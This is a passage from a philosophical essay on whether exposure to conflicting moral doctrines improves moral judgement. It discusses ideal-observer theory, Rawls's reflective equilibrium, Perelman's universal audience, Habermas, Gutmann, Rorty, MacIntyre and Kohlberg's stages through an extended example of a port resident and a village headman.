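The first is self-interest. A southern employer had nothing to gain from a stranger's bar fight, and southerners seem willing to apply their code to anyone in the same position. They can be impartial between persons in that sense and still disagree with northerners about what an insult justifies.

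The second explanation is disagreement about the facts. Everyone who read the letter knew what had happened in the bar. Southerners might change their minds if they vividly grasped how much violence their code produces, but they might also think honour is worth the violence. The entry leaves the burden of proof with those who predict a change. But it may dismiss this explanation too quickly, because if southerners believe that answering insults prevents worse attacks and northerners don't, they disagree about a fact that evidence could settle. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* is probably at odds with this suggestion, since it rejects the account of honour as deterrence and describes honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige. It concludes that honour has some moral plausibility in certain contexts, and that this supports pluralism, the view that there is more than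 one sound set of values. Pluralism would preserve moral objectivity, but a fully informed observer could then accept both codes and reach no single verdict on the fight.

The third explanation is irrationality. According to the entry, there is no known evidence that southerners have any cognitive impairment, and citing their views about honour as evidence would beg the question.

Economic games offer a cleaner test, because the experimenters tell the players all the relevant facts. *Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity*, by Machery, Kelly and Stich, discusses games that researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies. The players learned the rules, practised and answered questions to show they understood, but societies still differed widely in how their members shared a windfall. Strategy and attitudes to risk did not fully explain the differences, so Machery and colleagues attribute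 them to different views of fairness. But Moody-Adams's objection applies here too. Where accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, two players can know the same rules and still have different beliefs about what an offer means.

No one in these studies was fully informed or dispassionate, so their disagreements can't show that ideal observers would disagree. They do make it harder to assume that ideal observers would agree.

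### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

John Rawls began with a method rather than an imagined judge. In a 1951 paper, which Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he argued that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules, not on whether moral codes vary. His model was natural science, in which, as Piper explains, people provisionally accept whatever results from a sound procedure carried out correctly.

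The method Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts with considered judgements, the ones a person makes confidently, calmly and with nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would yield them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she can revise either. If the port resident holds that need alone should decide who gets help, but is certain that she may feed her own child first, she has to qualify the principle or give up the judgement. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements all fit together.

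In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles close to what she already believes, so she mostly smooths out inconsistencies in her existing views. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every plausible moral conception and the arguments for it, and her views may change radically. The wide version resembles the argument from exposure, except that she has to satisfy only herself. Rawls admitted that nobody can examine every possible conception. At most, a person can study those known from the tradition of moral philosophy and any others that occur to her. But a follower of Mozi, a Hopi elder and a Harvard professor inherit different traditions, and different conceptions will occur to them.

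According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Peter Singer read Rawls as treating particular moral judgements as data for testing theories. This comparison with science also has a weak point, because scientific data depend on Peirce's "external permanency", while a villager's considered judgements about kin come largely from the village. If he starts with forty firm judgements in favour of relatives and the port resident starts with three, both can find principles that fit their own judgements very well and still disagree.

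In 1971 Rawls declined to ask whether different people's considered judgements would lead to the same principles. He assumed that people would either reach about the same principles or divide along a few main lines. In 1975 he wrote that people might hold many contrary moral conceptions even if everyone reached wide reflective equilibrium.

### Brandt's test for desires

By 1979, when he published *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt was testing individual desires instead of consulting an ideal observer. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly calls to mind all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody praises, blames or argues with the person, because Brandt wanted any change in the desire to come from the facts alone.

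The test could remove some effects of upbringing. Brandt recognised that parents and teachers can instil desires and aversions that people would never have developed from their own experience of the thing desired or avoided. Suppose the villager dislikes giving bread to strangers only because his father used to scowl when anyone did it. The dislike might fade if the villager pictured often enough what the bread does for a hungry child.

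Brandt used "available" information to mean whatever the science of the person's own day accepts, together with what publicly accessible evidence and logic support. The villager's desires are therefore tested against facts his neighbours may not know, but not against later discoveries. A desire that passes the test in 1750 might fail it in 1950 solely because medical knowledge has changed. The test may also measure how deeply a desire is rooted rather than how well the facts support it. If a child is taught contempt for outsiders early and thoroughly enough, the contempt may survive any amount of repeated reflection on the facts, and Brandt's definition would then count it as rational.

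Piper argues more generally in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt's test fails to identify any desire as clearly rational because he kept it neutral about values. She also argues that benevolence does not qualify as rational on his account. If so, a person who cared nothing for strangers could complete the therapy flawlessly and still care nothing for them.

### One mind and many lives

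Some knowledge seems to require experience. The port resident can read that herders think nobody may sell water, but she may not understand what it is like to believe this without having lived as a herder. This is a problem for full-information theories, which say that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant, including what each possible life would be like. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no single mind could have all this knowledge at once.

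Sobel used the example of an Amish person who knows no other way of life. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what that life is like, so someone who remembers a career in the city can live on the same farm and say the same prayers without having the same experience. Trying several lives in turn raises a related problem, because each life changes how the next one feels. Ten years of trade may make herding feel like freedom, but someone who herded first may experience trade as corruption. The order therefore matters, and there are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which a person could live by twenty doctrines.

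We could imagine erasing her memory after each life and giving all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that a person who suddenly received so many memories could compare them. Rosati added that how people appreciate a life depends on their personality. Anyone able to appreciate every life would have to be very different from the person we started with, and the theory doesn't specify whose temperament she should have.

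Sobel and Rosati wrote about what is good for a person, but Firth's observer faces the same difficulty, since he has to imagine every situation vividly and then react to it as a single person. Joe Carlsmith and Lukas Gloor have more recently raised similar doubts about idealised values in general. A defender could keep only the conclusions that a reasoner would reach in every order. These might include the conclusion that torturing people for fun is wrong, but they are much less likely to include an exact share for cousins.

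### Whether fully rational people would converge

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith expected much more agreement than this. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has revised her desires until they form a coherent and unified set. Smith believed that all such people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He accepted that if they would not, there are no moral facts of the kind people ordinarily suppose.

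His evidence was that argument has already produced agreement on once bitterly disputed matters, such as slavery. Where disagreement persists, he noted, one side is often deferring to tradition or religious authority instead of reflecting. That describes some moral disputes well, but twenty-first-century philosophers still disagree about whether morality permits parents to put luxuries for their children ahead of strangers' lives, even though both sides have reflected on it for decades.

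The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2009 that rational people need not come to agree. She imagined "ideally coherent eccentrics", including a version of the emperor Caligula whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistake, and his desires are all consistent with one another. He enjoys his victims' suffering because he knows exactly how they feel. Street concluded that he has no reason to stop, because a person's reasons depend on the values he starts with. She did not expect real people to be like him, because human beings share an evolutionary history and so tend to start with similar values. That would also explain why so many of them agree.

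Smith can reply that Caligula is not fully rational, but he then has to identify Caligula's mistake without simply pointing to his cruelty. Requiring rational people to give some weight to everyone's suffering would put a moral doctrine into the definition of rationality, much as Campbell put benevolence into his observer.

However, the example of Caligula does not show that ordinary people would fail to converge. The villager and the preacher already care about both hunger and family. With more facts and more consistent desires, they might agree that it is wrong to let a stranger starve to buy a cousin a second coat, but they could still divide the rest of the money differently. A man who always reserves three quarters for relatives can be as consistent and well informed as one who always reserves a quarter.

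## Whose objections have to be answered

Even consistent and well-informed people might divide their money differently, so the port resident can't count on persuading every challenger. When she dropped every rule that some challenger rejected, one follower of D was enough to leave her with no rules. To keep any, she needs a standard for whose objections count and what counts as answering them. Philosophers have proposed several. But if such a standard makes sense only to people from the port, the argument from milieu applies to the standard as well as to the views that meet it.

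The proposals are easier to compare with a difficult challenger in mind. Suppose the villager's headman comes to the port to sell grain. Like the villager, he thinks relatives come first. He also thinks that only the heads of the founding families may discuss what the village owes to anyone, and that women, the young and outsiders should listen. When the port resident objects, he tells her he owes her no reply. A poor widow wants to speak at the village council, but he won't let her. No rule about who may speak is acceptable to both the headman and the widow, so the resident has to discount one of their refusals.

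### Why answer at all

The American philosopher James Sterba tried to derive the duty to answer objections from logic. A good argument does not beg the question by assuming what it sets out to prove. Sterba concluded that a rational egoist must be able to defend egoism to an altruist without taking egoism for granted. He thought only a compromise between self-interest and concern for others could pass this test, and he identified morality with that compromise.

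Cummiskey (2014), in *Reasonable Pluralism, Interculturalism, and Sterba on Question-Beggingness*, replies that Sterba conflates two requirements. A rational person may well need reasons that satisfy herself, but logic does not require her reasons to satisfy everyone who challenges her. Every argument begs the question against someone who rejects its premises. An egoist with no interest in justifying himself to other people has not begged any question, because he has not offered them an argument.

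The headman isn't selfish, but he is in the same position. He has reasons that satisfy him and sees no need to satisfy the port resident. So the argument from exposure goes beyond logic in requiring a reasoner to answer her challengers. Mill based this requirement on a different ground, that answering objections makes a person's judgement more reliable. That gives the resident a good reason to hear the headman out, since he knows more about villages than she does, but not to give him a veto. It won't lead the headman to hear the widow unless he suspects that she knows something he doesn't.

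### An audience of all reasonable people

Perhaps the resident only has to answer the challengers who would respond to good reasons. The best-known form of this idea is in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's *The New Rhetoric* (1958). It distinguishes persuading the people in front of the speaker, which can rely on whatever they happen to believe, from convincing, which is addressed to a universal audience of all rational beings. The speaker has to imagine this audience, since it never assembles. Its agreement is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", because he thinks anyone who understood his reasons would have to accept them.

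Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca conceded that different people and cultures imagine this universal audience differently. In a passage quoted by the podcast Mere Rhetoric (2016), they write that each person constructs it from what he knows of others, so that it stands above "the few oppositions he is aware of". The villager's audience has to rise above one opposition and the port resident's above twenty, but neither person's audience includes the objections of people they have never heard of.

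Schools help to form these pictures. *La notion d'auditoire universel chez Perelman* (Collinet, 2017) discusses the essay French pupils write for their final examination. Pupils are supposed to address the examiner as a stand-in for any rational being, which is one reason their own teachers do not mark the papers. Collinet wonders whether the exercise really serves to give a whole generation the same idea of what a rational being would accept.

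Collinet also says that when too many people refuse to agree, a speaker can exclude them from the community of reasonable beings and go on claiming universal agreement. Or he can rank them below a select group that is able to grasp the truth, as mystics do when they appeal to revelation. The port resident could exclude the headman as unreasonable. But the headman could do the same to her, or say that the ancestors gave the founding families an understanding that other people lack. Both could then claim that everyone whose agreement matters agrees with them.

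*Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) sets out a general dilemma that the rhetorician James Crosswhite described. If the universal audience has no particular beliefs, it has no basis for judging anything. If it has some, they may be the beliefs of one culture.

Tindale (2006), in *Perelman, Informal Logic and the Historicity of Reason*, defends Perelman against the charge that his theory makes any argument good if somebody accepts it. People reason within communities that have already judged many cases, and what Perelman called the rule of justice requires them to treat like cases alike. An argument that convinced them once should convince them in similar circumstances. Suppose the village council once moved the herds because a girl warned that the river was rising. The headman then has to explain why her word was good enough about the river but not about grain. But both the precedents and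 the sense of which cases are alike come from his own village. Tindale has shown that standards of argument do not vary from one speaker to the next, but the argument from milieu requires only that they vary between communities.

The idea of a universal audience is more useful to people whom others have left out. In 1998 the London police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, on a charge of torture. Britain's Law Lords ruled that he had immunity for crimes committed before 1988, when British courts gained the power to try torture committed anywhere. Someone the regime had tortured before then wrote an open letter to the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, conceding the point about the date but asking whether the earlier victims were not human beings too. *Perelman's Universal Audience* treats the letter as an appeal from the wording of a law to its spirit. The widow could make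 the same appeal to the council by asking whom the elders had in mind when they said that everyone agreed. It would work only if the elders already felt something for her as a human being. De Velasco (2005), in *Rethinking perelman's universal audience*, similarly finds the concept more interesting for political criticism than as a standard of rationality, because it draws attention to how societies construct what they call universal. That seems right, since the resident can use it to find people she has forgotten but not to prove that she has answered everyone.

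### Agreement among the reasonable, or among the affected

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls started from what he called reasonable pluralism, the fact that people who reflect freely go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He asked only that a society's basic political principles be acceptable to reasonable people, not to every challenger. Reasonable people, in his sense, are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals, and to keep to those terms if others do. They also accept that careful people can disagree because the evidence is complex and their experience differs, so they don't try to impose their whole doctrine by law.

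Rawls hoped that people with reasonable doctrines would reach an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same political principles for different moral reasons. In the port, a missionary might support freedom of worship because God wants willing believers, and a merchant because he thinks people should run their own lives. This is more than a truce, since neither would abandon the principle if his side became strong enough to win. But the consensus covers only basic political questions. It might settle whether the widow may speak at a public meeting, but it would leave the villager free to give his spare money to his cousin.

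The headman's refusal to treat others as equals makes him unreasonable in Rawls's sense, so the principles need not be acceptable to him. If he lived in the port, he would still have the same rights as anyone else, including the right to argue that women should be silent. Rawls thought that if doctrines like the headman's threatened to overturn just institutions, a democracy should contain them as it would war or disease. But in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that liberal societies should tolerate a "decent" hierarchical society that respects basic human rights and consults every group, even if its members do not have an equal say. If the headman's council consulted the widow through a representative and had to reply to her complaint, Rawls might have wanted the port to leave his society alone.

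Rawls said openly that he drew the basic ideas behind his rule, including the idea of citizens as free and equal, from the public culture of democratic societies. This suits his aim of finding fair terms for people who already live in such a society, but it does not help the argument from exposure. If we set aside the people who reject equality, the rest will accept it, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Sen's complaint that Rawls's procedure leaves a group's shared assumptions unexamined applies here too.

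The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted a rule that did not depend on democratic culture. In his discourse ethics, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a real discussion under fair conditions. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may be coerced. Habermas thought that people who argue seriously presuppose these conditions. People who argue to others that those others should not be heard contradict themselves, because offering someone reasons means treating that person as able to judge them.

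The headman avoids the contradiction by not arguing with the resident. Habermas answered that nobody can live a normal life without giving and asking for reasons. This is true, but the headman gives reasons to the other heads of families, and in doing so presupposes only that *they* may answer him. Habermas needs a further premise to extend this to everyone the headman's decisions affect, namely that people should have a say in the norms they live under. The headman denies that premise. People give reasons in every known society, so this rule depends less on a single culture than the earlier ones do, but the premise needed to include the widow is a moral one.

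In practice, no real discussion is completely fair. *Perelman's Universal Audience* notes that Habermas distinguished a rational consensus from a merely factual one. Crosswhite thought the ideal conditions had too little content to explain what would motivate the participants. If the widow depends on the headman for grain, she may agree with him even when nobody threatens her. Some of those affected can't speak at all. Someone would have had to represent the infants of Athens, and an Athenian representative would have brought his own view of what infants are owed.

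### Fixed principles, and debate about the rest

In *The Challenge of Multiculturalism in Political Ethics*, Gutmann (1993) looked for a position between relativism and a complete moral code for the whole world. A cultural relativist would tell the port resident that the headman's rule is just in his village because the villagers understand justice that way. Gutmann replies that a community seldom has a single understanding of justice. Fewer than 40 per cent of nineteenth-century Mormon families practised polygamy even at the height of Mormon devotion to it, though outsiders thought of Mormons as uniform. One man told his wife that God had revealed he should marry a certain girl. The next morning she told him she had received her own revelation, to shoot any woman who became his second wife, and he remained monogamous.

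A relativist could go by the dominant understanding instead, but it may dominate only because powerful people taught it to everyone else. Gutmann adds that people who hold such a view do not defend it by saying that it is dominant. For example, they used to say that women belonged at home because nature had made them unfit for public life. This claim about women would be false even if everybody believed it.

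Gutmann also rejects the opposite extreme, that one full set of principles settles every question of justice everywhere. Her main example is abortion. Both sides agree that nobody should kill innocent people except in self-defence, and that women should otherwise control their own bodies. They disagree about whether a fetus at an advanced stage is fully a human being, and she thinks no current argument can settle that.

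Her own position, deliberative universalism, has two parts. Some principles hold everywhere because nobody could reasonably reject them, such as those against murder, torture and arbitrary arrest. Where reasonable people remain divided, they should debate the matter with mutual respect and reach a decision that they can later revise. Gutmann suggests three tests for whether an argument is reasonable:

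- it takes a moral point of view and does not merely serve the speaker's interests;
- its factual claims and logic are open to challenge by the best available methods of inquiry;
- any premises that evidence and logic can't settle are not wildly implausible.

The headman's view that relatives come first passes these tests, at least if he would let other families follow it too, so it belongs in the debate. Whether his view about who may speak passes depends on his reasons. If he says that women and the young have poor judgement, he is making a factual claim, and the girl's warning about the river is evidence against it. If he says that the ancestors revealed the rule and that nobody may question them, he fails the second test. Gutmann excludes claims that rest only on revelation when they conflict with considerations of human well-being that everyone can assess. She rejects Nazi racial policy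 on similar grounds, because its supporters could not have justified it to its victims and did not allow anyone to challenge their false claims about Aryan superiority.

Gutmann grants that nobody has found a standpoint outside all cultures, and that what counts as reasonable depends on the knowledge people have. But she denies that a critic must therefore speak from inside just one culture. When Martin Luther King opposed the Vietnam War in the name of human brotherhood, he used an idea that belongs to American Christianity and to many other traditions. A critic can also draw on the tradition she is criticising. Gutmann's example is Orthodox Judaism, which excludes women from the sacred duty of studying the Talmud but also teaches that God made both sexes in his image. If the headman's village honours a grandmother who chose its site, the widow can appeal to that in a similar way.

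Much depends on where Gutmann draws the line between fixed principles and open questions. She considers a law enforcing monogamy open to debate but female circumcision in a Sudanese village unjust, even though most of the men and women there supported it. Her reason is that it irreversibly affects children who can't give informed consent. Her verdict seems correct. But a villager who cared more about belonging than about consent would ask why this wasn't a reasonable disagreement too, and Gutmann's tests do not obviously provide an answer.

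Her best example of learning from abroad comes from France. In 1991 the United States Senate held hearings on Clarence Thomas, a Supreme Court nominee whom a former colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Many French people ridiculed American sensitivity on the subject. In one French poll, 20 per cent of women said they would not feel harassed if an interviewer asked them to undress. Yet the publicity started France's first extended public debate about harassment, and the cabinet approved a bill to make workplace harassment a crime. Foreign attitudes clearly helped to change French ones. Whether the change was an improvement is a separate question. Most readers will say it was, but they will be judging the process by its result.

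### Intellectuals as judges

A resident who can't find a neutral rule might look for neutral people. The sociologist Karl Mannheim thought he had found people who came close. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) he argued that political thinking depends on social position, so landowners, factory owners and workers each see part of society clearly and miss the rest. He thought someone who understood where each view came from could combine what was sound in them, so he did not conclude that all views are equally good.

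Mannheim gave this task to intellectuals. They come from every class, so they bring its conflicts with them, and their shared education makes them confront opposing views. He described them as only loosely attached to any class, a phrase he took from the sociologist Alfred Weber. Their synthesis would never be final, because each generation would have to remake it as society changed. This is the same argument from exposure, applied to a whole social group instead of the port resident.

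One objection is that intellectuals have a social position too. They live on salaries, fees or patronage, and they gain influence when people believe that educated judgement is best. They may easily overlook what a herder knows but can't put in writing. Karl Popper made a similar objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He suspected that believing one has escaped ideology might itself be the ideology of a small group, and observed that people who are sure they have shed their prejudices are often the most prejudiced. In his view, science is objective because scientists publish their work and rivals criticize it, not because each scientist is impartial. A Robinson Crusoe with a perfect laboratory would lack something essential to science, because nobody could check his results.

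Mannheim called intellectuals "loosely attached", so pointing out that they have some attachments does not refute him. But those attachments mean that somebody has to check their synthesis, and it is unclear who could do that except the people whose views went into it. Mannheim's intellectual would regard the headman as the spokesman of a society organised by kinship, and would keep whatever seemed sound in his outlook. He might understand the headman very well, but he would have explained the headman's objection instead of answering it, and the headman would have had no chance to say that the explanation was wrong.

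### Openness as a local custom

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought the search for neutral rules and neutral judges was a mistake. Cahoone, in *Why There Is No Problem of Cultural Relativism*, discusses what Rorty called his "frank ethnocentrism". Rorty supported universal rights and rational criticism as part of modern Western culture, not as valid in themselves. He thought liberals belong to a culture that takes pride in learning from others and is suspicious of its own self-regard. This openness is their custom, just as silence before the elders is the custom in the headman's village. They can keep practising it without proving it right from a standpoint everyone shares.

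On this view, the port resident does not need a rule for who counts as a challenger. She answers the people with whom she can have a useful conversation. Rorty thought liberals would find a determined enemy of liberal democracy too far from their own views to take seriously, even though they could not refute such a person from neutral premises.

Rorty still had a good deal to say to the headman. He recommended telling stories that help people imagine the lives of those they look down on, and he thought people listen better when they feel safe. The resident could tell the headman about a widow who knew where the good seed was and starved because nobody asked her. The resident could also show him how the port's assemblies work, or appeal to things he already believes. But Rorty gave up the claim that if the headman listened to all this and was unmoved, he would be making a mistake by any standard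 beyond the port's. A skilful singer from the village might also use tales of treacherous foreigners to turn the port against strangers, and Rorty could object to these songs only by the port's standards.

Rorty may have had more trouble with doubters at home. Suppose a young man in the port asks why he should go on listening to foreigners. "That is our custom" is a weak reply, because the port's customs include asking whether customs deserve to survive. Gutmann's objection to cultural relativism applies here, since people who value openness usually say that it helps them notice their errors or that foreigners deserve a hearing. Rorty could call these reasons part of the custom, but that wouldn't answer the young man, who wants to know whether they are good reasons.

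Cahoone doubts that cultures are as separate as Rorty's picture requires. He denies that people have the ultimate set of beliefs that Rorty imagined, on which the others rest and which nobody can compare with reality. He imagines two women at a lunch counter, one who thinks everything is mental and one who thinks everything is physical. When one drops her spoon, the other catches it, and their opposed theories of what a spoon is make no difference. Cahoone thinks a culture's beliefs are also loosely connected, so people can disagree about deep matters and still share most of the rest. Openness is also found outside the modern West. The great trading cities of the premodern world knew a lot about other peoples, and any society that receives visitors has to distinguish rules for its own members from rules for everyone. The headman does this if he excuses a guest from the village fast but not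 from the ban on theft. Cahoone limits his argument to claims to knowledge and allows that moral norms may really vary. His examples make it likely that the headman and the resident understand each other well enough to argue, but they don't show that the two share enough to agree.

### How one tradition can learn from another

Alasdair MacIntyre agreed with Rorty that nobody reasons from outside every tradition, but he did not think people must simply stand by their own. By Cahoone's account, MacIntyre thought the members of a tradition inherit problems as well as texts and customs, and that the tradition makes progress when they solve a problem they already recognise. A better theory also explains why the earlier one failed. Einstein's physics solves problems that Newton's could not, and shows why Newton's works as well as it does.

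MacIntyre called it an epistemological crisis when a tradition runs out of ways to solve its problems. Its members may then find that a rival tradition can solve those problems and also explain why their own could not. They can judge the rival superior by the standards they already have, without needing a neutral one.

Suppose the headman's council exists to keep the founding families from starving. Each spring the heads of families report how much seed they have, and the council shares it out. The harvest fails three times despite good rain. The elders blame neglected rites and perform them more carefully, but the harvest fails again. A grain merchant from the port then suggests that the heads of families exaggerate their stores out of pride, and that the women who manage the storerooms know the true figures but are not allowed to speak. If the elders check and find that he is right, they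 can use the port's custom of hearing everyone to explain a failure that they had recognised but could not account for. The headman might then let the women speak, having learned from a rival without accepting any of the port's ideas about equality.

That makes MacIntyre more promising than Rorty as a guide to the unpersuaded, because the headman can discover by his own standards that he was wrong. This is real progress, but it depends on several conditions that often fail. One is that people have to regard their failure as a failure, and the elders might have gone on blaming the rites. Gutmann quotes a nineteenth-century Mormon wife who admitted that plural marriage was a trial but added that the Lord had said he would have "a tried people". If people count hardship as a test of faith, no amount of it will produce a crisis.

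Someone also has to understand both traditions from the inside. MacIntyre pointed out that only a truly bilingual person can tell that a phrase has no translation. The herder's daughter who moved to the port might explain its assemblies to the council in terms the elders respect. But MacIntyre thought that a bilingual person may, for example after a conquest, face two traditions that share no standard for choosing between them, so that she takes a side even when she names a town. Unless she has a third language rich enough to describe both traditions fairly, she has no rational way to choose, and he considered this the one situation in which a person has no rational alternative to relativism.

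The comparison with physics also makes moral progress look easier than it is. Followers of Newton and Einstein could agree on what they measured. The village and the port agree that a failed harvest is bad, but they may not agree that the widow's silence is bad in itself. The headman has found a reason to listen to women who know about grain, but that reason doesn't apply to the widow when she speaks about what the village owes her. If he later finds a better way to measure the stores, he may stop consulting the storekeepers. For him to accept their equal standing in the way MacIntyre describes, his own tradition would need a problem that only equal standing could solve.

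MacIntyre's account also needs at least one standard that applies across traditions, since it counts solving old problems and explaining past failures as an advantage for any tradition. Cahoone suggests that many cultures might accept a general version of this test in some contexts. The standard is modest, and the elders were already using it when they tried to find out why the harvest failed. But it compares only traditions that have met, and it can't rank two that are both doing well by their own standards. By this standard, the port resident may benefit less from twenty challengers than from one who can explain a failure that already troubles her, such as people going thirsty in a port where anyone may buy water.

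## What contact with other cultures does to moral judgement

Psychologists have studied people who have seen more of the world than others, and some researchers have run experiments that changed whom people met or what they read. Most of this research tests something narrower than the argument from exposure, because the participants encounter other cultures or opinions but seldom have to respond to them.

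### Kohlberg's stages

In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began asking people to judge moral dilemmas. His first subjects were 84 adolescent boys. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they approved of the theft, and he sorted those reasons into six stages. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, define the stages roughly as follows. The right-hand column adds reasons the villager might give for feeding a hungry cousin.

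| Stage | What makes an act right | The villager's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It obeys authority and avoids punishment | "The elders will beat me if I don't." |
| 2 | It serves one's interests, often through a fair exchange | "He will feed me when my harvest fails." |
| 3 | It is what people expect of a good son, friend or cousin | "A decent man looks after his family." |
| 4 | It fulfils a duty that keeps society going | "The village would fall apart if we neglected this." |
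| 5 | It respects rights that any society should uphold | "He has a right to live, whatever our custom is." |
| 6 | It follows principles that treat all persons as equals | "I would accept this rule whichever of us I was." |

Kohlberg thought that people everywhere go through the stages in this order, although many stop partway, and that each stage is an improvement on the one before. At Stage 5, a person realises that many of her values belong only to her group, and she ranks them below basic rights. According to the argument from exposure, meeting conflicting doctrines has a similar effect. If that is right, people who have met more doctrines should reach the last two stages more often.

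In principle, Kohlberg's scheme ranks reasons rather than conclusions. The villager could still put relatives first and reach Stage 6 if he defended this as a rule that everyone, including strangers, could accept. If he said only that a good man looks after his family, he would be at Stage 3.

Few people reach the highest of Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Snarey and Samuelson call Stage 5 "uncommon" and Stage 6 "mercurial", and Kohlberg's group eventually stopped scoring Stage 6 because it appeared in so few interviews.

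### Where the highest stages appear

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries that had used Kohlberg's interview. As Snarey and Samuelson summarise his results, the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups. Principled reasoning, meaning Stage 5 or above, appears to some degree in all complex societies with elaborate education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan. The samples that lacked it were mostly from tribes and villages, so the difference was more between village and city than between the West and everywhere else.

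John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues published a second review in 2007, covering 75 studies from 23 countries. The review strengthened the case that the early stages are universal, but it could not show where the highest ones appear, because the studies used Gibbs's questionnaire, which scores only the first four stages. It asks people how important it is to keep a promise or save a life, and why. Gibbs doubts that Stages 5 and 6 are natural stages. He regards them as reflection on ethics that some people take up, often with the help of higher education.

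One of the village studies shows differences that these averages hide. In a Kipsigis community of 54 households in western Kenya, neighbours settled minor disputes at open meetings. For *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning*, Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) interviewed six men whose help people often sought in these disputes, and six others of similar age, schooling, religion and wealth. They adapted Kohlberg's dilemmas to the setting. In one, a father demands money his son has earned, after promising that the boy could keep it.

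On Kohlberg's scale, 300 points correspond to Stage 3. The twelve men scored between 257 and 321, and in five of the six pairs the respected man scored higher than his neighbour. A man's score also rose with the number of people who named him as one of the most honest and respected in the community (a correlation of 0.72). Only four men used any Stage 4 reasoning, and nobody reached Stage 5. The respected men and their neighbours gave nearly the same verdicts. For example, four men in each group said it was right to steal the drug.

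The sample is tiny, and the scores can't show whether hearing disputes improved the respected men's reasoning or whether people turned to them because they already reasoned well. But schooling was unrelated to the men's scores, so a person may advance, at least through the lower stages, by listening to quarrelling neighbours who share her doctrine.

### Wider experience or an educated idiom

The developmental reading of these results is that people reason in more complex ways when their lives require it. A villager who knows everyone can manage with loyalty and reputation, but a port resident who deals with strangers needs rules that hold between people who have nothing else in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes the view behind this reading, that very different upbringings produce similar patterns because people face similar problems in living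 together. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, judged that the data supported a single sequence of stages across cultures.

Kohlberg's critics suspect instead that the top of the scale rewards the way educated city people talk. Harkness and colleagues point out that the purpose of a Kipsigis meeting is to restore peace between the parties, not to uphold an abstract principle of justice, so its leaders consider the disputants' status and what each will accept. A leader who understands that a son has a right to his wages, but thinks that insisting on it would only prolong the quarrel, would earn little credit for this reasoning under Kohlberg's scheme.

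Scorers can also misread people. When a Kipsigis man says a father "must educate" his son, he usually means the father must pay the school fees. A rater who took him to mean moral guidance in general could have put him at a different stage. In this study, a member of the team could explain such phrases to the raters. Edwards (1985), a member of the same team, later asked whether any aspect of moral values can be taken out of its setting for comparison without being distorted. Snarey defends the stages, but he and Samuelson report that non-Western groups hold genuine ethical principles that the scoring manual does not cover.

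The problem is easier to see in the Defining Issues Test, a written test based on Kohlberg's theory in which people read a dilemma and rate ready-made considerations by importance. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest scores, and the psychologist James Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. This assumes that philosophers know best about ethics, whereas a chess test could reasonably be anchored to experts because they beat other people.

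In 1983 the British psychologists Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone asked students to take this test twice, once as themselves and once as someone with extreme political views would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical would. Apparently they already understood the principled considerations but thought others mattered more, so their lower scores as themselves reflected their doctrine rather than their moral development. Kohlberg's interview is harder to fake, however, because people have to produce the reasons themselves.

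Education also affects what people regard as a moral question. Haidt and two colleagues (1993) told 360 Brazilian and American adults and children about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong. The students may have reasoned better, or they may have picked up the outlook of their universities. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, suggest that psychologists looking for universal principles are likely to underestimate such differences.

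People at lower stages, such as a villager at Stage 3, may also be able to stand up to those around them. Kohlberg classified reasoners as heteronomous if they relied on authority and fixed rules, or autonomous if they judged for themselves and considered each party's point of view. Either type can occur at any stage. Snarey and Samuelson report his results for 26 participants in Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which a man in a lab coat told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. None of the heteronomous participants refused to continue, but 86 per cent of the autonomous ones did, whatever their stage. Both groups were small.

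I would expect both readings to be partly right, but neither gives the argument from exposure what it needs.

Kohlberg defined the top of his scale as reasoning from impartial principles, so the finding that city people score higher can't show that those principles are better supported. It also doesn't show that exposure to other cultures raised the scores. Cities have more schools, courts and written law than villages, and any of these could lead people to argue from rights.

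### Travel, relativism and cheating

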